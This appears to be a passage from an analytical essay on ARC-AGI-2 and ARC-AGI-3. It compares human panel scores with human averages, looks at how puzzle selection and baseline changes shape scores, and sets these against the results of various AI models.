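The first term subtracted is the chance that everyone fails, and the second is the chance that exactly one person succeeds.

| Chance for one person | At least two of 10 people | At least two of 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.851 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.264 | 0.966 |

If 60% of people solve each puzzle, a group of ten will almost always include at least two people who solve it. The panel score rises with the size of the group. With 50 people, even a puzzle that only one person in ten solves will probably count as one that people can solve.

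The formula assumes that everyone has the same chance of solving a puzzle and that one person's success does not affect another's. If researchers assign people to puzzles at random and test them separately, differences in ability matter little, because *p* can stand for the share of the population who would solve the puzzle. Differences between puzzles matter more. If half the puzzles have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.3, the average is still 60%, but the expected panel score is about 92.5%. The crowdworkers' results show the same effect. If every puzzle had a 64.2% success rate, the chance of ten people all failing the same one would be about 1 in 29,000, yet on five of the 400 evaluation puzzles, everyone who tried failed.

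The average person can fail four puzzles in ten even though people, as a group, can solve nearly all of them. None of the crowdworkers was given more than ten puzzles, so the 98.8% does not show that any one of them could have solved 98.8%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about individuals. It describes a small test in which two people tried the original private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. This shows that an individual can solve nearly all of those puzzles, but not how many people could.

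Pooling results raises the scores of programs as well as people. In a 2020 competition on ARC, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, while all the entries together solved 49%. A comparison that credits people with every puzzle at least one person solved should also pool the programs' results, or give one program as many attempts as the whole group of people had.

### Keeping only the puzzles that people solved

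The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. To test the candidate puzzles, it brought 407 people to supervised 90-minute sessions. Participants earned $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each puzzle they solved. They came from many occupations, and none of the background factors that Chollet and colleagues recorded clearly predicted who did well.

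The foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two people had each solved at least part of it within two attempts. Roughly one-third of the puzzles had more than one grid to complete, so a person could solve part of one without finishing it, although the paper also reports that two testers completed every puzzle in the evaluation sets. The selection rule guaranteed the 100% panel score before any machine took part.

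The LessWrong essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* interprets the ARC Prize foundation's chart as showing more than 300 candidate puzzles that fewer than two people solved. The foundation's summary, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), lists 1,417 candidates. If both counts refer to the same pool, the panel score before selection was at most about 79%.

The selection is a sensible way to build a test, because a puzzle that nobody can solve may be faulty. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers similarly threw out distracting sentences that contradicted the right answer. But the selection guarantees the 100% score, so the score doesn't measure people's ability. It would probably fall if the foundation gave each puzzle to ten new people, because some of the puzzles passed by luck. By the formula above, a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve has about a 26% chance of being solved by at least two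 people out of ten.

The testers were members of the public, and different people tried different puzzles. Readers can easily mistake the panel for a real group that took the whole test. The Decoder, a news site, reported that "a panel of 10 experts" had reached 100%.

### Five averages for one test

The average is hardly simpler, because it depends on which attempts researchers count:

| Human average | What it covers |
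|---|---|
| 75% | Attempts grouped by puzzle, after selection |
| 66% | Individual grids, apparently also after selection |
| 62% | All 13,405 attempts at individual grids, including candidates later dropped |
| 60% | The launch announcement's average for the semi-private set |
| About 53% | The LessWrong estimate for the semi-private set |

The semi-private set matters most because the foundation uses it to score commercial models. Its 120 puzzles are hidden from the public, but the companies whose models are tested may see them. The easier public training puzzles probably raised the 75% score a lot.

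The 60% figure comes from ARC Prize's launch announcement (2025). The 53% estimate is the average of about 4.8 solvers per puzzle divided by the nine or ten people who, according to the foundation, tried each one. That divisor is uncertain because the published totals imply only about 7.3 attempts per grid across all the candidates, which would raise the estimate to 66%.

All these averages may also understate what people could do with more persistence. Chollet and colleagues counted it as an attempt whenever someone looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds. As the LessWrong essay points out, people who get $5 per solution and have 90 minutes earn the most by quickly giving up on hard puzzles.

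The launch announcement also compares people's scores on the two versions of ARC, but the older and newer scores aren't quite comparable. It gives a human average of 64.2% on the original puzzles and describes its scores as based on two attempts, but LeGris and colleagues reported 64.2% after three attempts and 60.2% after two. The source of the announcement's 98% panel score for the original puzzles is less clear. The LessWrong essay attributes it to one of the two people who tried the private puzzles. However, a note in the announcement links it to the public evaluation set, where 97.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one crowdworker within two attempts. In either case, the score doesn't follow the two-solver rule used for ARC-AGI-2.

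### Above the average person and below the panel

In May 2025, the choice between an average and a panel did not affect the verdict, because OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the semi-private set, far below every human score. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2 reached 52.9%, level with the lowest estimate of the human average and below the others. Google's Gemini Deep Think then scored 85%, well above all the averages but 15 points below the panel.

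Later scores come from ARC Prize's running list, *Results*. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, scored 61.3%, above two of the five averages for people and below the other three. Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% that month. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November, far above the average person but below the panel.

The remaining gap of 4.2 points is about five of the 120 puzzles. It is weak evidence that people have an ability GPT-6.2 lacks, because the foundation chose puzzles that people could solve. As far as the LessWrong author knows, no individual has scored 100% on the set. The author also predicted that no machine would ever score above 95%, partly because some puzzles might have several reasonable answers. GPT-6.2's score makes it less likely that many puzzles are ambiguous in this way, unless the model has learned which answers the designers prefer.

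AI models may have had a lot of practice on puzzles like these. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that the leading models have probably trained on large numbers of them. It reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt did not explain the code. The human testers had only a short tutorial. People who had practised for a few days might have a higher average score, but nobody has published such a comparison for ARC-AGI-2.

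None of these scores measures brittleness by itself. The closest measure is the change in scores from the original puzzles to ARC-AGI-2. One version of o3 fell from 53.0% to 3.0%, while both human scores barely changed. The average after two attempts went from 60.2% to 60%, and the panel score went from 98% to 100%.

Many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules that affect each other, which should make them harder than the old ones even for someone who understands the format. The human scores also stayed level partly because the foundation dropped puzzles that were too hard for people, and its testers were better paid than the crowdworkers. The 50-point fall shows that o3's skill did not extend to harder puzzles, but treating the whole fall as brittleness would be unfair. GPT-6.2 loses only 2.7 points between the two versions, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 loses 27.7.

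### Games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few controls, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The foundation again paid members of the public to attend 90-minute sessions, this time in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they completed. It planned to have ten people try each game, none of whom had seen it before. A game could enter the test only if at least two people completed every level. Otherwise, the developers revised it or the foundation left it out. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore also results from this selection.

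ARC Prize published its records for the 25 public games in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, a rough average of 42%. All ten players completed one game, but only two of 14 completed another. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the private ones, so the average for the private games is probably lower.

The number of players varied too. One public game had 54 attempts and 15 full solutions, and would have passed with far fewer players. But the number should be the same for every game, because having more players makes a game more likely to pass. By the formula, a game that one person in ten can complete has about a 26% chance of passing with ten players and about 41% with 14.

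### How a changed human baseline raised the scores

ARC-AGI-3 does not simply count completed games. On each level, it compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25% for it, and a player who does not finish the level scores zero. Later levels count for more.

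At first, the human baseline for a level was the second-lowest number of actions anyone had needed to complete it. On 14 April 2026, the foundation replaced it with the median among the people who completed the level. The technical paper calls this the "upper-median", which presumably means the higher of the two middle values when the number of players is even. Suppose four people finish a level in 20, 30, 50 and 90 actions. The old baseline is 30 and the new one is 50. A machine that takes 60 actions scores 25% against the old baseline and 69% against the new one.

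The foundation said it made the change because comparing everyone with one of the best players partly measured luck. On at least one level, an early choice that players could not have known was bad made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. On the same day, the foundation raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient player could make up for one poor level. It reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

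A changed human baseline was therefore one of two causes of the April rescoring, and probably the main one for weak models. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the player completes. A model that finishes only the first level does not benefit from the higher maximum, because it has no other completed level with a low score to offset. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* also lists updated versions of several games on that date, which could have changed some scores slightly.

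Half a point is large compared with the best score at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 0.37%, but it did not change the verdict. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, a few weeks later, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games.

The new baseline does not describe a typical tester either. It leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, which may leave only two or three people on the last level of a hard game. The LessWrong user momom2 adds in *momom2's Shortform* that the baseline may be close to the best possible play in one game and far from it in another. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, because it was arguing that the official test understated its model's ability.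 But the estimate is plausible, because players completed the public games less than half the time.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores on the semi-private games for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between a game and a model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and requires a model to write down any information it needs to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning available and condenses long sessions.

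As on ARC-AGI-2, the lower score falls between the two human baselines, above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester and below the 100% that the foundation gives for people. OpenAI's estimate comes from the easier public games, so the average tester would probably score even lower on the semi-private ones.

Astra's higher score also reaches the panel's. In another run with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline covers only people who completed the level, so Astra was beating the typical successful player.

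The Provider Adapter seems to be the fairer choice for a comparison with people. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down, so taking this ability away from a model adds a demand that people did not face. The foundation also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It now reports both scores and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

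Earlier models also did much better under other conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official setup, which describes each grid as text, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long sessions. When Han and colleagues showed the same model pictures of the grids, as people had seen them, its score rose to 47.3%, almost exactly OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. With a more elaborate system for looking back at earlier pictures, it reached 99.0%. These scores are all from the public games, so they are not directly comparable with Astra's.

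*DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of large grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, and people did not have the efficiency advantage they have on the original games. Five games is a small sample, but the result suggests that some of the early gap between people and AI came from handling large grids rather than from working out unfamiliar rules.

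In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Weaker models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 roughly matches the average person on ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.82% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which would be a poor result against any human baseline.

### What a panel and an average are good for

The best argument for a panel is that it checks the test. If two members of the public solve a puzzle independently, the puzzle has an answer that people can find without special training, and a machine's failure is hard to blame on a faulty question. Tang's brainteasers lacked this check. A panel score is also less sensitive to poor motivation than an average score, because lapses lower the average but hardly affect whether two of ten people succeed.

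LeGris and colleagues make a similar argument about competence. They think their average reflects what Mechanical Turk workers do at a certain rate of pay, and they expect it to change if the pay or the sample does. They consider the share of puzzles that at least one person solved a more lasting measure of what people can do. That is true of people as a group, but critics who call a machine brittle compare it with one person who understands the problem, whereas a panel score combines the best performances of many people.

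An average at least reflects the puzzles people failed. Someone who solves six out of ten ARC puzzles has clearly shown some ability to work out unfamiliar rules, despite failing the other four. A machine with the same score deserves the same credit, provided it didn't need far more practice. Requiring the machine to score 100% would hold it to a standard that most of the human testers also missed.

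A machine can beat the average human score and still lose to most people. Suppose six people score 80% and four score 30%. Their average is 60%, so a machine that scores 65% is above average but loses to six of the ten. The crowdworkers' scores were spread out much like this, with many people solving everything and a substantial minority solving nothing. Reporting all the individual scores would show how many people a machine had beaten.

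The particular mistakes are more useful than either score for judging whether a machine works unlike a human mind. LeGris and colleagues found that the wrong grids produced by people and by two language-model programs were about equally far from the right answer but differed from each other. People were also more likely than the programs to submit a copy of a grid they had been shown. This may mean that they gave up, as some people who took ConceptARC apparently did, rather than that they reasoned differently.

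Finding out what individuals can do on ARC-AGI-2 would not be very hard. The testers spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each grid, so one person could work through a set of 120 puzzles in about five or six hours, spread over several sessions. If the foundation paid a few dozen new people to do this, it could report their average score, the best individual score and the share of puzzles that at least two of them solved. We would then know whether GPT-6.2's 95.8% is higher than any of them can score, or only higher than most people score in a 90-minute session.
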